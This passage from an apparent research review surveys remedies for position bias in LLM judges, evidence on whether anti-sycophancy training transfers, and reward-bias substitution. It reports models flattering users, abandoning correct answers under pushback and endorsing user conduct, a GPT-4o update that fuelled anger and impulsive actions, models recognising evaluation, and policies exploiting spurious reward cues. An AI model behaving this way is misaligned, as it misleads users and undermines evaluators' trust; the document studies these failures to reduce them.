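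Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped most models in English. Li and colleagues describe thinking models as nearly immune, but they base this on two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias to begin with. Since option A is always first in their tests, the gaps could come from the letters as well as the positions.

Position bias also occurs with documents. When one of 20 documents contained the answer, the gap between the best and worst positions for that document averaged 4.1 points. Most models did better when it was near the beginning or end.

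### Every order or only the rotations

The simplest remedy is to shuffle the options of each training question once, which adds no examples. A developer can also include each question in several orders. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC) put each option in each position once. Eight options have 40,320 possible orders but need only eight rotations.

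Rotations make the answer independent of position, but they keep each option next to the same neighbours. A model that picks whatever follows a certain wrong option would give the same answer under every rotation, so training on rotations wouldn't reveal its fault. Using a random sample of the 24 possible orders avoids this.

Even perfectly balanced data may not remove position bias. When a judge can't distinguish the better of two responses, always picking the first is right half the time, as good as any other guess, so rewarding correct verdicts doesn't discourage the habit. Supervised training pushes the judge's probabilities towards 50% each, but if it always gives the more probable verdict, even a 51% to 49% split decides the outcome.

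### Swapping the responses a judge compares

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported strong position bias in every judge it tested, most often towards the first answer. The usual safeguard was to judge each pair twice, once in each order, and call it a tie if the verdicts disagreed. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, objected that this doubles the cost and leaves the judge as biased as before.

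Zhu and colleagues trained judges with 7 to 33 billion parameters on 100,000 examples. In each example, GPT-4 scored two answers to a question and explained its scores. A program then swaps the two answers, their scores and the answer numbers in the explanation, a method they call swap augmentation. The judge has to give each answer the same score in either position.

Swapping also stops the judge from learning GPT-4's own position bias. GPT-4's scores may favour the first answer, but after swapping, each answer has the same scores in both positions. GPT-4's mistakes about which answer is better remain in the labels.

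Zhu and colleagues measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. Consistency was 68.9% for GPT-3.5 and between 74.8% and 84.3% for two earlier trained judges. They report that their techniques, including swapping, significantly improved the consistency of their own judge. The trained 7B version needed only one run per pair and could judge 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight A100 chips.

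### Rewarding a judge for being right in both orders

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several remedies on the same training data. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before giving a verdict. The data consisted of 22,000 synthetic pairs of responses. For the 17,000 pairs based on user requests, the worse response answered a distorted version of the request. For the 5,000 based on mathematics problems, the worse response had a wrong final answer.

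One version of the judge received each pair of responses in one random order, and another received each pair in both orders. These two versions got a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. A third version also received both orders but got the reward only when both verdicts were correct. A fourth scored each response separately, on a scale from 0 to 10, and got the reward when the better response had the higher score.

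The third version's reward discourages guessing by position. If the judge can't tell which response is better, always picking the first one shown earns nothing, because it is right in only one of the two orders. Guessing at random in each order earns 1/4 on average, and picking the same response in both orders earns 1/2 on average.

The table shows how often each judge was right in both orders and how often its verdict flipped. Separate scoring can't produce flips, so the table shows how often it produced ties instead. PPE Correctness has 12,700 pairs with checkable answers, and JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs.

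| Judge (8B) | PPE: right in both orders | PPE: flips or ties | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| One random order | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Reward only if right in both | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |
| Separate scores | 53.8% | 9.4% | 57.7% | 8.0% |

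On PPE, including both orders reduced flips no more than one random order did. The stricter reward cut flips by another 8.1 points, but only 4.8 points of these became right in both orders, while the other 3.3 became wrong in both. Accuracy in a single order stayed at about 58% to 59% in both versions, so the stricter reward mainly made the judge more consistent rather than better at telling good responses from bad ones.

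Separate scoring did best here because it removes order from the prompt, and the model already gave fewer ties than flips before training. But a judge that scores responses separately can't compare them directly. For a 70B judge, the advantage was smaller. Separate scoring was right on 65.0% of PPE pairs, compared with 61.2% for pairwise judging trained on both orders, and both were right on 60.0% of JudgeBench pairs.

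### Training on an average over orders

Consistency training has no clean target for position, but averaging a model's predictions over answer orders can provide one. Liusie and colleagues ran a teacher model on all $K!$ orders of a question's $K$ options and averaged its probabilities for each answer. They then trained a much smaller student to reproduce these averages whatever order it saw, which requires no labelled answers.

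They tried two kinds of student, one that works alone and one that also receives a single answer from the teacher and learns to correct it. The table shows results for a student with 330 million parameters. The teacher was Llama 2 7B for four-option reading questions and FlanT5-11B for choosing the more coherent of two summaries. Order sensitivity ranges from 0, where order has no effect, to 1.

| Model | Reading: accuracy | Reading: order sensitivity | Summaries: accuracy | Summaries: order sensitivity |
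|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, one order | 61.2% | 0.67 | 61.6% | 0.42 |
| Teacher, average of all orders | 68.3% | 0 | 68.9% | 0 |
| Student alone | 47.9% | 0.11 | 65.1% | 0.04 |
| Student with one teacher answer | 68.1% | 0.25 | 66.1% | 0.03 |

On summaries, the student outperformed the teacher's single-order answers and depended little on order. On reading questions, it was too weak to use alone. Smaller students scored about 27% on these questions, with order sensitivities as low as 0.05, because order has little effect on a model that can barely distinguish the options. When given one teacher answer, the student nearly matched the averaged teacher, but this still requires running the teacher once per question.

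Running the teacher takes most of the compute for training. To match the averaged teacher, the student needed about 30,000 reading questions with 24 orders each, or 720,000 teacher runs. For summaries, it needed only 2,000 examples with two orders each, or 4,000 runs. A developer who can see the teacher's answers but not its probabilities can sample answers instead, and 32 per reading question, each from a random order, were enough.

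Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, trained the original model instead of a student. They added a small adapter, a set of extra weights that a developer can switch off for other tasks, and trained it to reduce

$$\sum_{\pi}\big(\log P(o \mid \pi) - \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[P(o \mid \pi)]\big)^2 + \lambda H$$

The first term penalises differences between an option's probability in one order $\pi$ and its average over orders. A model could reduce this term to zero by giving every option the same probability, so the entropy term $H$ penalises evenly spread probabilities. Training uses at most 24 orders per question and does not use the correct answers. After training, the model answers each question in one run.

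Across three models of about 3 billion parameters and four datasets, the permutation bias metric fell by an average of 58% and the fluctuation rate by 52%. The effect varied widely, and for Phi-2 the bias metric fell by only 20% on science questions and 16% on telecommunications questions, while accuracy rose by less than one point on each. A competing method that combines the answers from forward and reversed orders reduced the bias metric more on both.

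The metric can also be misleadingly small. With eight options, the probability of each tends to be low, so these probabilities have less room to vary. Llama 3.2 scored only 0.005 on an eight-option dataset, but averaging its answers over different option orders raised its accuracy from 48.9% to 83.7%.

### Averaging when the model is used

Averaging over every answer order when the model answers a question removes order sensitivity completely, because the average is the same whichever order the answers were originally in. In Liusie and colleagues' tests, this raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on commonsense questions from 62.1% to 72.0%. It raised FlanT5-11B's accuracy on reading questions only from 88.8% to 88.9%, because order had little effect on that model's answers to them.

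A correction that takes less compute rescales the probabilities of A, B, C and D so that none has an overall advantage. For Llama 2 7B on reading questions, this lowered order sensitivity only from 0.67 to 0.58, so a fixed preference for a position or letter caused a small part of this sensitivity.

Averaging over every order takes two runs for a pair of responses and 24 for four options. Guda and colleagues reduce the computation by processing the question once and reusing the result for each order of the options. If the question takes 100 tokens and the four options together take another 100, 24 separate runs process 4,800 tokens, while their method processes 2,500. In their tests, it saved 36% to 55% of tokens. Averaging improved accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but Phi-2's accuracy on science questions fell from 55.2% to 45.5%.

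For a model that answers few questions, averaging is simpler than training. When a judge labels millions of pairs for reinforcement learning, judging every pair twice would double the cost, so training or separate scoring makes more sense.

### Transfer to other tasks and numbers of options

A model that has learned to ignore order in one task may still follow it in another. FlanT5's training included many multiple-choice questions, and its 11B version had an order sensitivity of 0.10 to 0.21 on such questions but 0.38 to 0.44 when comparing summaries. The 3B version, also instruction-tuned, stayed at or below 0.20 on summaries, so this doesn't always happen. Liusie and colleagues tested their student models only on the kind of task the models were trained on.

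Guda and colleagues tested transfer by training the adapter on one dataset and evaluating it on the other three. The permutation bias metric fell by 32% to 86%. The fluctuation rate fell by 63% to 76% in Llama 3.2 and Phi-2, but by only 1% to 16% in Qwen2.5, so the adapter stabilized Qwen's probabilities more than its answers.

Two of these adapters were trained on eight-option questions and tested on questions with two to five options. Llama's metric fell by 86% and its fluctuation rate by 63%, but its accuracy also fell, by 8.5% relative to the original. Qwen's metric fell by 32%, while its fluctuation rate and accuracy hardly changed. The subject and the number of options both changed, so these results don't isolate the effect of either.

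Position bias also appears when a judge scores a single response. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that read a rubric describing what earns each score from 1 to 5, then choose the score that fits, as in a multiple-choice question. The researchers rotated the list of scores forwards and backwards into ten orders, so that each score appeared in each position twice. An unbiased judge would then pick each position 20% of the time.

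On a set of news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position 27.8% of the time, while Gemma-3-27B picked it 11.5% of the time and the last position 31.4%. GPT-OSS-120B picked each position about equally often. A single correction for all judges, such as always listing the scores in reverse, would therefore help some and harm others. Scores also have a natural order, unlike ordinary options, so a list that runs 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 may confuse a judge.

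The order of the criteria also affects scores. When a prompt asked for separate scores on qualities such as coherence and relevance, reordering the criteria shifted one judge's average score for a criterion by up to 0.80 points on the five-point scale. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion.

Such shifts can change which response wins. When Xu and colleagues replaced the standard rubric order with an average over ten orders, the top-rated of four responses changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may not be due to bias, because the standard order gives whole-number scores that often tie, and averaging can break the ties. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts.

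Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference, and more reasoning didn't reliably help the two GPT-OSS judges. Averaging scores over ten orders brought them significantly closer to human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly for strongly biased judges. Three orders gave 70% of the gain and five gave 87%, while repeating the same order ten times gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. Xu and colleagues trained no models, so they didn't test whether training on shuffled rubrics would remove the bias.

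## Whether less agreement with stated opinions means less sycophancy elsewhere

Training a model to ignore a user's stated opinion often helps in similar situations, such as when the topic changes or the user presses harder. It is much less clear that this training reduces flattery or approval of bad conduct. In the models studied so far, praise and agreement depend on internal signals that researchers can change separately. When one team retested Wei and colleagues' synthetic data on two Gemma models, some measures of sycophancy improved, others stayed the same and a few got worse.

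### Four behaviours under one name

Researchers use "sycophancy" for at least four behaviours. A model may echo an opinion the user has stated, abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it, praise the user's work more than it deserves, or endorse something the user has done. Wei and colleagues' examples cover only the first of these.

The tests for these behaviours also differ. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks three of the behaviours through the stages of a model's training. It measures echoing with Perez and colleagues' opinion questions. It measures giving way with SycEval, which counts how often a model changes a correct answer to a wrong one after a rebuttal. It measures endorsement with ELEPHANT, which tests how far a model protects the user's self-image in social and moral dilemmas.

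Most research on sycophancy concerns open disagreements about facts. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 study models abandoning a correct answer to agree with a user's mistake. Only 12 study open praise of the user's work or abilities, and one studies subtler deference, such as lowering standards for a user who seems less able.

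Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, but deferential language averaged only 0.21. Although 94.3% of the researchers agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, their individual ratings matched poorly, with a reliability of 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Technical terms also vary between papers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* uses "progressive sycophancy" to mean changing a wrong answer to a right one, while Ye and colleagues' review uses it to mean agreeing with an incorrect rebuttal.

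### Whether sycophantic models are sycophantic in every way

A model's score on one kind of sycophancy is a poor guide to its score on another. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested in SycEval but the least in ELEPHANT. This is only one model, but broader comparisons agree. *ELEPHANT* (2025) reports no correlation between social sycophancy and agreement with stated claims. *Syco-bench*, a set of four tests of flattery and deference, finds mostly weak relations between its tests, though it notes that some may not measure sycophancy well.

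These comparisons use models that different companies trained in different ways. One company may have worked on factual errors and another on tone, which would make the scores unrelated even if a single fix could improve both. To find out whether the behaviours share a cause, researchers have to change one behaviour within a model and see whether the others change too.

### Steering agreement and praise separately

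Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, did this for three behaviours: repeating a user's false claim (sycophantic agreement), repeating a true one (genuine agreement), and praising the user. They used arithmetic problems and simple factual questions, keeping only those the model answered correctly when no user gave an opinion. They independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the response contained praise. For example, a response that calls the user brilliant and repeats their claim that 18 − 12 is 5 shows both praise and sycophantic agreement.

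For each behaviour, the team averaged the model's activations over examples that show it and subtracted the average over examples that don't:

$$w = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

The result $w$ is a direction in the space of activations. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, which is almost perpendicular, but it rose somewhat from layer 30 onwards. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

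The team then steered the model by adding a multiple of one direction to its activations while it answered. They steered towards more sycophantic agreement and praise, and towards less genuine agreement. The table shows how many percentage points each behaviour changed, averaged over layers, and the largest change in either of the other two behaviours.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
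|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

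This is good evidence that praise is separate from agreement. It is weaker evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate from each other, because the models started out accepting nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. From that starting point, a single internal signal for agreeing with the user would produce much the same table. Turning it up would mainly make the models accept more false claims, since their acceptance of true ones was already near its maximum. Turning it down would mainly make them reject more true claims, since their acceptance of false ones was already near zero.

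Two other tests avoid most of this problem. In the first, Vennemeyer and colleagues removed the part of each direction that it shared with the other two, and could still steer each behaviour with the remainder. In the second, they used questions about common misconceptions. Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers before steering, so sycophantic agreement had room to rise or fall. Steering sycophantic agreement changed it at least 4.5 times as much as it changed genuine agreement. Steering genuine agreement was less selective, with a ratio of 2.9.

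The separation was less clear in SYCON-Bench's five-turn conversations. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give way 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for steering towards genuine agreement. But the number of times the model changed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively. Neither kind of steering changed the amount of praise.

Steering can change a model's agreement without changing its praise, but fine-tuning is less precise and might affect both. Other researchers have steered "sycophancy" as a whole with some success. Vennemeyer and colleagues say this works because a direction averaged over mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour. By analogy, a training set that included examples of both flattery and false agreement might reduce both, but a set that covers only stated opinions does not directly train the model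 to flatter less.

### Giving way on facts and on opinions

Related behaviours can also be linked differently inside different models. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied conversations in which a user pushes back after the assistant has corrected a false claim or declined to take sides on an opinion. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect when the model gave in to the user. They tested whether a probe trained on factual claims also worked on opinions, and vice versa.

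Each figure below is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen sycophantic response above a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Probe trained on | Gemma 3 12B: facts | Gemma 3 12B: opinions | Llama 3.1 8B: facts | Llama 3.1 8B: opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

A probe for sycophancy about either facts or opinions works nearly as well on the other kind in Gemma, but loses much of its accuracy in Llama. The steering directions for facts and opinions were also similar in Gemma but not in Llama, with cosine similarities of +0.84 and −0.11. The team tried to remove subtle differences between the two sets of conversations, such as length and phrasing, but acknowledges that some probably remain.

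For Llama, two separate directions worked better than a single combined one. The combined direction lowered the rate of giving way to 11% on facts and 14% on opinions before too many responses became impossible to classify, while separate directions lowered it to 9% and 7%. A developer who trains only on factual claims might therefore see good transfer to opinions in one model and little in another. Baez and colleagues didn't test this by training, and with only two models we can't tell what causes the difference.

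### Transfer to new wordings and kinds of pressure

The evidence that a reduction in sycophancy carries over is better when the behaviour stays the same and only the topic or wording changes. Wei and colleagues' training also reduced sycophancy about false sums, and Chua and colleagues' training also reduced it when the user asked "Are you sure?".

Shapira and colleagues found similar transfer when they removed weights from a model instead of training it. They collected 512 examples in which Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B gave up a correct answer, either because the user suggested a wrong one or merely expressed doubt. For each weight $w$, they estimated how much the loss $\ell$ on the sycophantic response would rise if they set the weight to zero:

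$$\Delta \ell \approx -w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

A large positive value means the weight supports the sycophantic response. After protecting weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, they set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights, out of several billion, to zero.

With these weights removed, the models gave in to users less often. The improvement also held for a question set not used to choose the weights, for more natural phrasings, and for other forms of pressure, such as a user who offers a reason or says which answer they want. Scores on general tasks hardly changed, but removing random weights of similar size also left general performance almost intact. Stable scores alone therefore don't show that the right weights were chosen, and the transfer across forms of pressure is more informative.

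But the pruned models also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools, even when the correction was right. When the team repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original set. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the reliable-source set is related to the original but far from identical.

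The team also looked for evidence that the same mechanism underlies overly positive feedback on a user's work and excessive validation of a user's judgements or morals, but found no consistent evidence that it does. A single fix may therefore work across many ways of contradicting the model on a fact without reducing excessive praise or moral approval.

### The synthetic-data recipe on Gemma 2

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, tested Wei and colleagues' recipe on several kinds of sycophancy at once. They followed the published code to fine-tune Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, two small open models from Google, and compared the results with other methods on nine scores:

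- **Picking sides** is how much the model favours the user over a friend in an argument. A negative score means that it favours the friend.
- **Mirroring** is how far the model's position moves when the user takes a different one.
- **Attribution bias** is how much better the model rates an idea when the user is said to have had it. A negative score means that it rates other people's ideas higher.
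- **Delusion acceptance** is how far the model plays along with delusional statements instead of countering them.
- **Open-ended choices** come from 53 questions, each with a sycophantic and a neutral response to choose from. One score records sycophantic choices and the other records neutral ones.
- **Opinion questions** are Perez and colleagues' tests on language processing, politics and philosophy. The three scores are the share of answers that match the user's view.

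The first four come from Syco-bench. O'Brien and colleagues generally treat a higher score as more sycophantic. For picking sides and attribution bias, however, the ideal is zero, because a model that always favours the other person is also judging by who is speaking. On the opinion questions, a model that ignores the user's view should match it about half the time if the views are balanced.

The team's own method, "selected neurons" in the table, trains only about 3% of the neurons in certain blocks of the network. They chose these neurons using a probe for sycophancy and a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features. Each training example pairs a question containing a user's false belief with Gemini's answer to the same question without that belief. This resembles consistency training, except that the target answers come from another model.

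| Score | 2B: untreated | 2B: synthetic data | 2B: selected neurons | 9B: untreated | 9B: synthetic data | 9B: selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking sides | −0.28 | −1.82 | 0.23 | 1.21 | −0.89 | 0.42 |
| Mirroring | 4.39 | −0.36 | 2.68 | 4.25 | 5.22 | 1.80 |
| Attribution bias | 0.53 | −0.74 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Delusion acceptance | 2.90 | 3.52 | 3.30 | 3.00 | 3.55 | 3.43 |
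| Open-ended: sycophantic | 37.0% | 48.1% | 37.0% | 33.3% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Open-ended: neutral | 69.2% | 50.0% | 61.5% | 69.2% | 46.2% | 69.2% |
| Opinions: language processing | 91.3% | 49.3% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 83.4% |
| Opinions: politics | 50.2% | 49.1% | 79.6% | 74.2% | 74.6% | 86.1% |
| Opinions: philosophy | 90.4% | 79.7% | 50.2% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 60.8% |

The recipe worked best at reducing the 2B model's agreement with stated positions. Mirroring almost disappeared, and agreement with users fell by 42 points on language processing questions and by 11 on philosophy questions. Language processing also improved the most in Wei and colleagues' own tests.

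On two other scores, the 2B model seems to have overcorrected. It had slightly favoured ideas attributed to the user and now favoured other people's ideas by a larger margin. In arguments, it had been close to neutral but now clearly sided with the friend. One wouldn't expect this from the balanced design of Wei and colleagues' data.

The results for the 9B model were mostly disappointing. Agreement on all three sets of opinion questions stayed within half a point of its starting value, although the recipe had lowered it in every Flan-PaLM model. Mirroring increased. Only the score for picking sides moved closer to its ideal, but the model went from favouring the user to favouring the friend. It's unclear why the opinion answers barely changed when other scores did.

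Both models became more accepting of delusional statements and did worse on the open-ended choices. The percentages fit groups of 27 and 26 questions, which would mean the models made two or three more sycophantic choices and five or six fewer neutral ones. With so few questions and no error ranges on the scores, small differences are weak evidence. After training, the 2B model also scored close to 50% in both groups, about what random choice would produce, so it may have become worse at judging responses generally without becoming more sycophantic.

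None of the other methods improved every measure either. In O'Brien and colleagues' figures, training the selected neurons raised agreement with the user on the politics questions in both models, while sycophantic choices on the open-ended questions stayed level in one model and rose in the other. They nevertheless write that the training reduced sycophantic choices on the open-ended questions and all three sets of opinion questions. Pinpoint tuning barely changed the opinion answers but lowered delusion acceptance, to 2.50 in the 2B model and 2.30 in the 9B model.

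### Approval of what the user has done

Many conversations about personal conduct are not much like correcting a factual error, because there is no answer key and the user may not have stated an opinion. A user might describe a quarrel in a way that makes the other person look unreasonable, and a sycophantic model would accept that account without agreeing with a false claim.

*ELEPHANT* tested prompts and supervised fine-tuning on posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts are labeled with who was at fault, which made it possible to train on the verdict. Emotional validation and indirect wording were easier to reduce than moral endorsement, indirect advice about what to do, and acceptance of the user's framing. The paper suggests that the harder behaviors require a better understanding of the situation to fix, whereas validation and indirect wording are largely matters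 of language.

On open-ended questions, telling GPT-4o to avoid each kind of social sycophancy lowered all its sycophancy scores. But when the researchers read the responses, they found that accepting the user's framing and giving indirect advice were still hard to reduce without making the answers worse. A model can therefore sound less flattering while still giving users the approval they wanted.

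OpenAI reported changes to reduce sycophancy when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. But Ye and colleagues report that, in tests with ELEPHANT, the model was still substantially sycophantic when giving advice on personal matters.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model went well beyond echoing opinions. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first account, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

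OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists changes to "core training techniques and system prompts" among its remedies. These could include targeted synthetic data, but the phrase is too general to tell. OpenAI removed the fault by returning to an earlier version, without any corrective training, so the episode is evidence about how sycophancy can arise but not about whether synthetic data can cure it.

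*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) says that Anthropic used synthetic data about relationship advice to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had first analysed about 38,000 conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic chose relationships because that topic had the largest number of sycophantic conversations.

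Pushback from users contributed to the problem. People pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere, and the sycophancy rate was 18% in conversations with pushback and 9% in those without. Anthropic identified common forms of pushback, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a flood of one-sided detail, and built synthetic scenarios around them. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and another instance of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles for the model.

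The training target here depends on a model's judgement, unlike in Wei and colleagues' recipe. Anthropic doesn't say how often the imaginary user's objection was justified. If it rarely was, the training could make the model stubborn as well as less sycophantic.

Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, having them continue as if the earlier replies were their own. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and the rate also fell across personal guidance overall. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flattered a user who wanted their intelligence estimated from their writing, while Mythos Preview declined to give an estimate.

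This result is encouraging for transfer because the improvement appeared in real conversations and outside the topic of the synthetic data. But Anthropic cautions that many things change between model generations and that it had no comparison model trained without the new data. The test conversations may also exaggerate the gain. If some came from Opus 4.6, that model was tested partly on its own known failures, while Opus 4.7 was not. Comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the relationship data would show how much the data contributed, and repeating the comparison on the other topics would show how far the effect spread.

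### Harmful requests and broader misalignment

A model that is less eager to please might also be more willing to refuse a harmful request. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) tested this by changing a model's activations during fine-tuning to strengthen or weaken a feature linked to sycophancy, then removing the intervention before evaluation.

Strengthening the feature during training made the model less sycophantic afterwards, and weakening it made the model more sycophantic. A likely reason for this counterintuitive result is that the added signal already accounted for the sycophantic answers in the training data, so the weights changed less to fit them. Large changes to the feature made the effect less specific and reduced the quality of responses.

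The team then compared sycophancy on 400 prompts with refusal of 296 clearly harmful requests. Sycophancy changed substantially in both directions, but refusal rates didn't consistently change with it. The intervention was not synthetic data, so another method might have different effects. Even so, the result gives developers no reason to expect a model with a lower sycophancy score to refuse more harmful requests, and the rise in harmful compliance that Africa and Mani found after consistency training is a further reason for caution.

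*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) made models more sycophantic by fine-tuning them on sycophantic data. If agreement with users' opinions were a major cause of worse behaviour, this training should make that behaviour more common. Misalignment scores rose by less than 5 percentage points over the original models in tests covering false beliefs, harmful requests, open-ended questions and deception.

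The fine-tuned models became better at recognising that they were being evaluated, and the improvement was statistically significant in three of the four. The researchers take this as support for their hypothesis that some apparent misalignment in experiments comes from models giving experimenters the behaviour they seem to expect. If they are right, training against sycophancy could lower misalignment scores by making a model less responsive to those expectations, without changing how it behaves outside tests.

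## What a policy does once one cue is removed from its reward

Training a policy against a corrected reward can also change cues that the correction didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution when another spurious cue changes and the responses get no better. In their main experiment, a length penalty made a small model's responses shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer trivia questions correctly. They prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't rule this out. The experiment used a penalty instead of new training pairs, so it is only indirect evidence about synthetic data.

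### Where developers check a correction and where it acts

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of prompts and responses, such as the pairs in RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues call the distribution of these examples the audit distribution, $\mu_{\text{aud}}$. A trained policy writes its own responses, which follow a different distribution, $\mu_\pi$.

To measure how much a reward $r$ relies on each cue, they fit a linear regression of $r$ on a list of features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ over the audit examples. The simplest correction for cue $i$ subtracts its share, where $g_i$ is its regression weight:

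$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Repeating the regression on the same examples gives cue $i$ a weight of exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. The correction therefore passes this check by construction, regardless of how a policy later behaves under the new reward.

To define the possible outcomes, let $\pi$ be the policy trained on $r$ and $\pi'$ the policy trained on $r'$. Let $R$ be the quality the developer actually wants. The two quantities that matter are the change in quality and the change in each of the other spurious cues:

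$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi'}}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R], \qquad \Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi'}}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\phi_j]$$

| Quality of responses | Other spurious cues stay the same | Another spurious cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

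Lamparth and colleagues' definition of substitution includes decreases as well as increases. If a length correction made a policy less accurate and less flattering, they would count that as substitution, even though the policy wouldn't have replaced one cue with another in the ordinary sense.

### An example with two cues

Suppose a reward model adds up length, stated confidence and accuracy with equal weight, while the developer cares only about accuracy. Each feature is measured in standard deviations, and $\beta = 1$. In the starting policy, the features follow a Gaussian distribution. Length has a correlation of $\rho$ with confidence and $\sigma$ with accuracy, and confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated.

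For a reward with weights $c$ and a starting policy with correlation matrix $\Sigma$, the best policy under the KL penalty shifts the feature averages by $\Sigma c/\beta$, so confidence rises by $1 + \rho$ and accuracy by $1 + \sigma$. If the developer removes length from the reward, both rise by 1 instead, a change of $-\rho$ for confidence and $-\sigma$ for accuracy.

If longer responses contain more hedging, $\rho$ is negative. Rewarding length then holds confidence down, and removing that reward lets confidence rise. Lamparth and colleagues describe optimisation pressure moving from one cue to another, but in this example the reward for confidence is the same before and after the length reward is removed.

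The table shows five starting policies, all trained with the same reward and the same correction.

| Length and confidence ($\rho$) | Length and accuracy ($\sigma$) | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
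| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

A benchmark with fixed responses would give the same result for every row, because nothing it measures depends on the starting policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove their impossibility theorem with a similar construction. For any fixed $\beta$, they find four starting policies that share the same $\mu_{\text{aud}}$, $r$, $r'$, $R$ and features. Any score of the form

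$$B\big(\text{joint distribution of } r,\, r',\, R,\, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K \text{ under } \mu_{\text{aud}}\big)$$

is then identical for all four, yet training leads to success, success with a side effect, harmful substitution and overcorrection respectively. This covers ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed pairs and any combination of such scores. It holds even for a benchmark that includes the true quality of every response.

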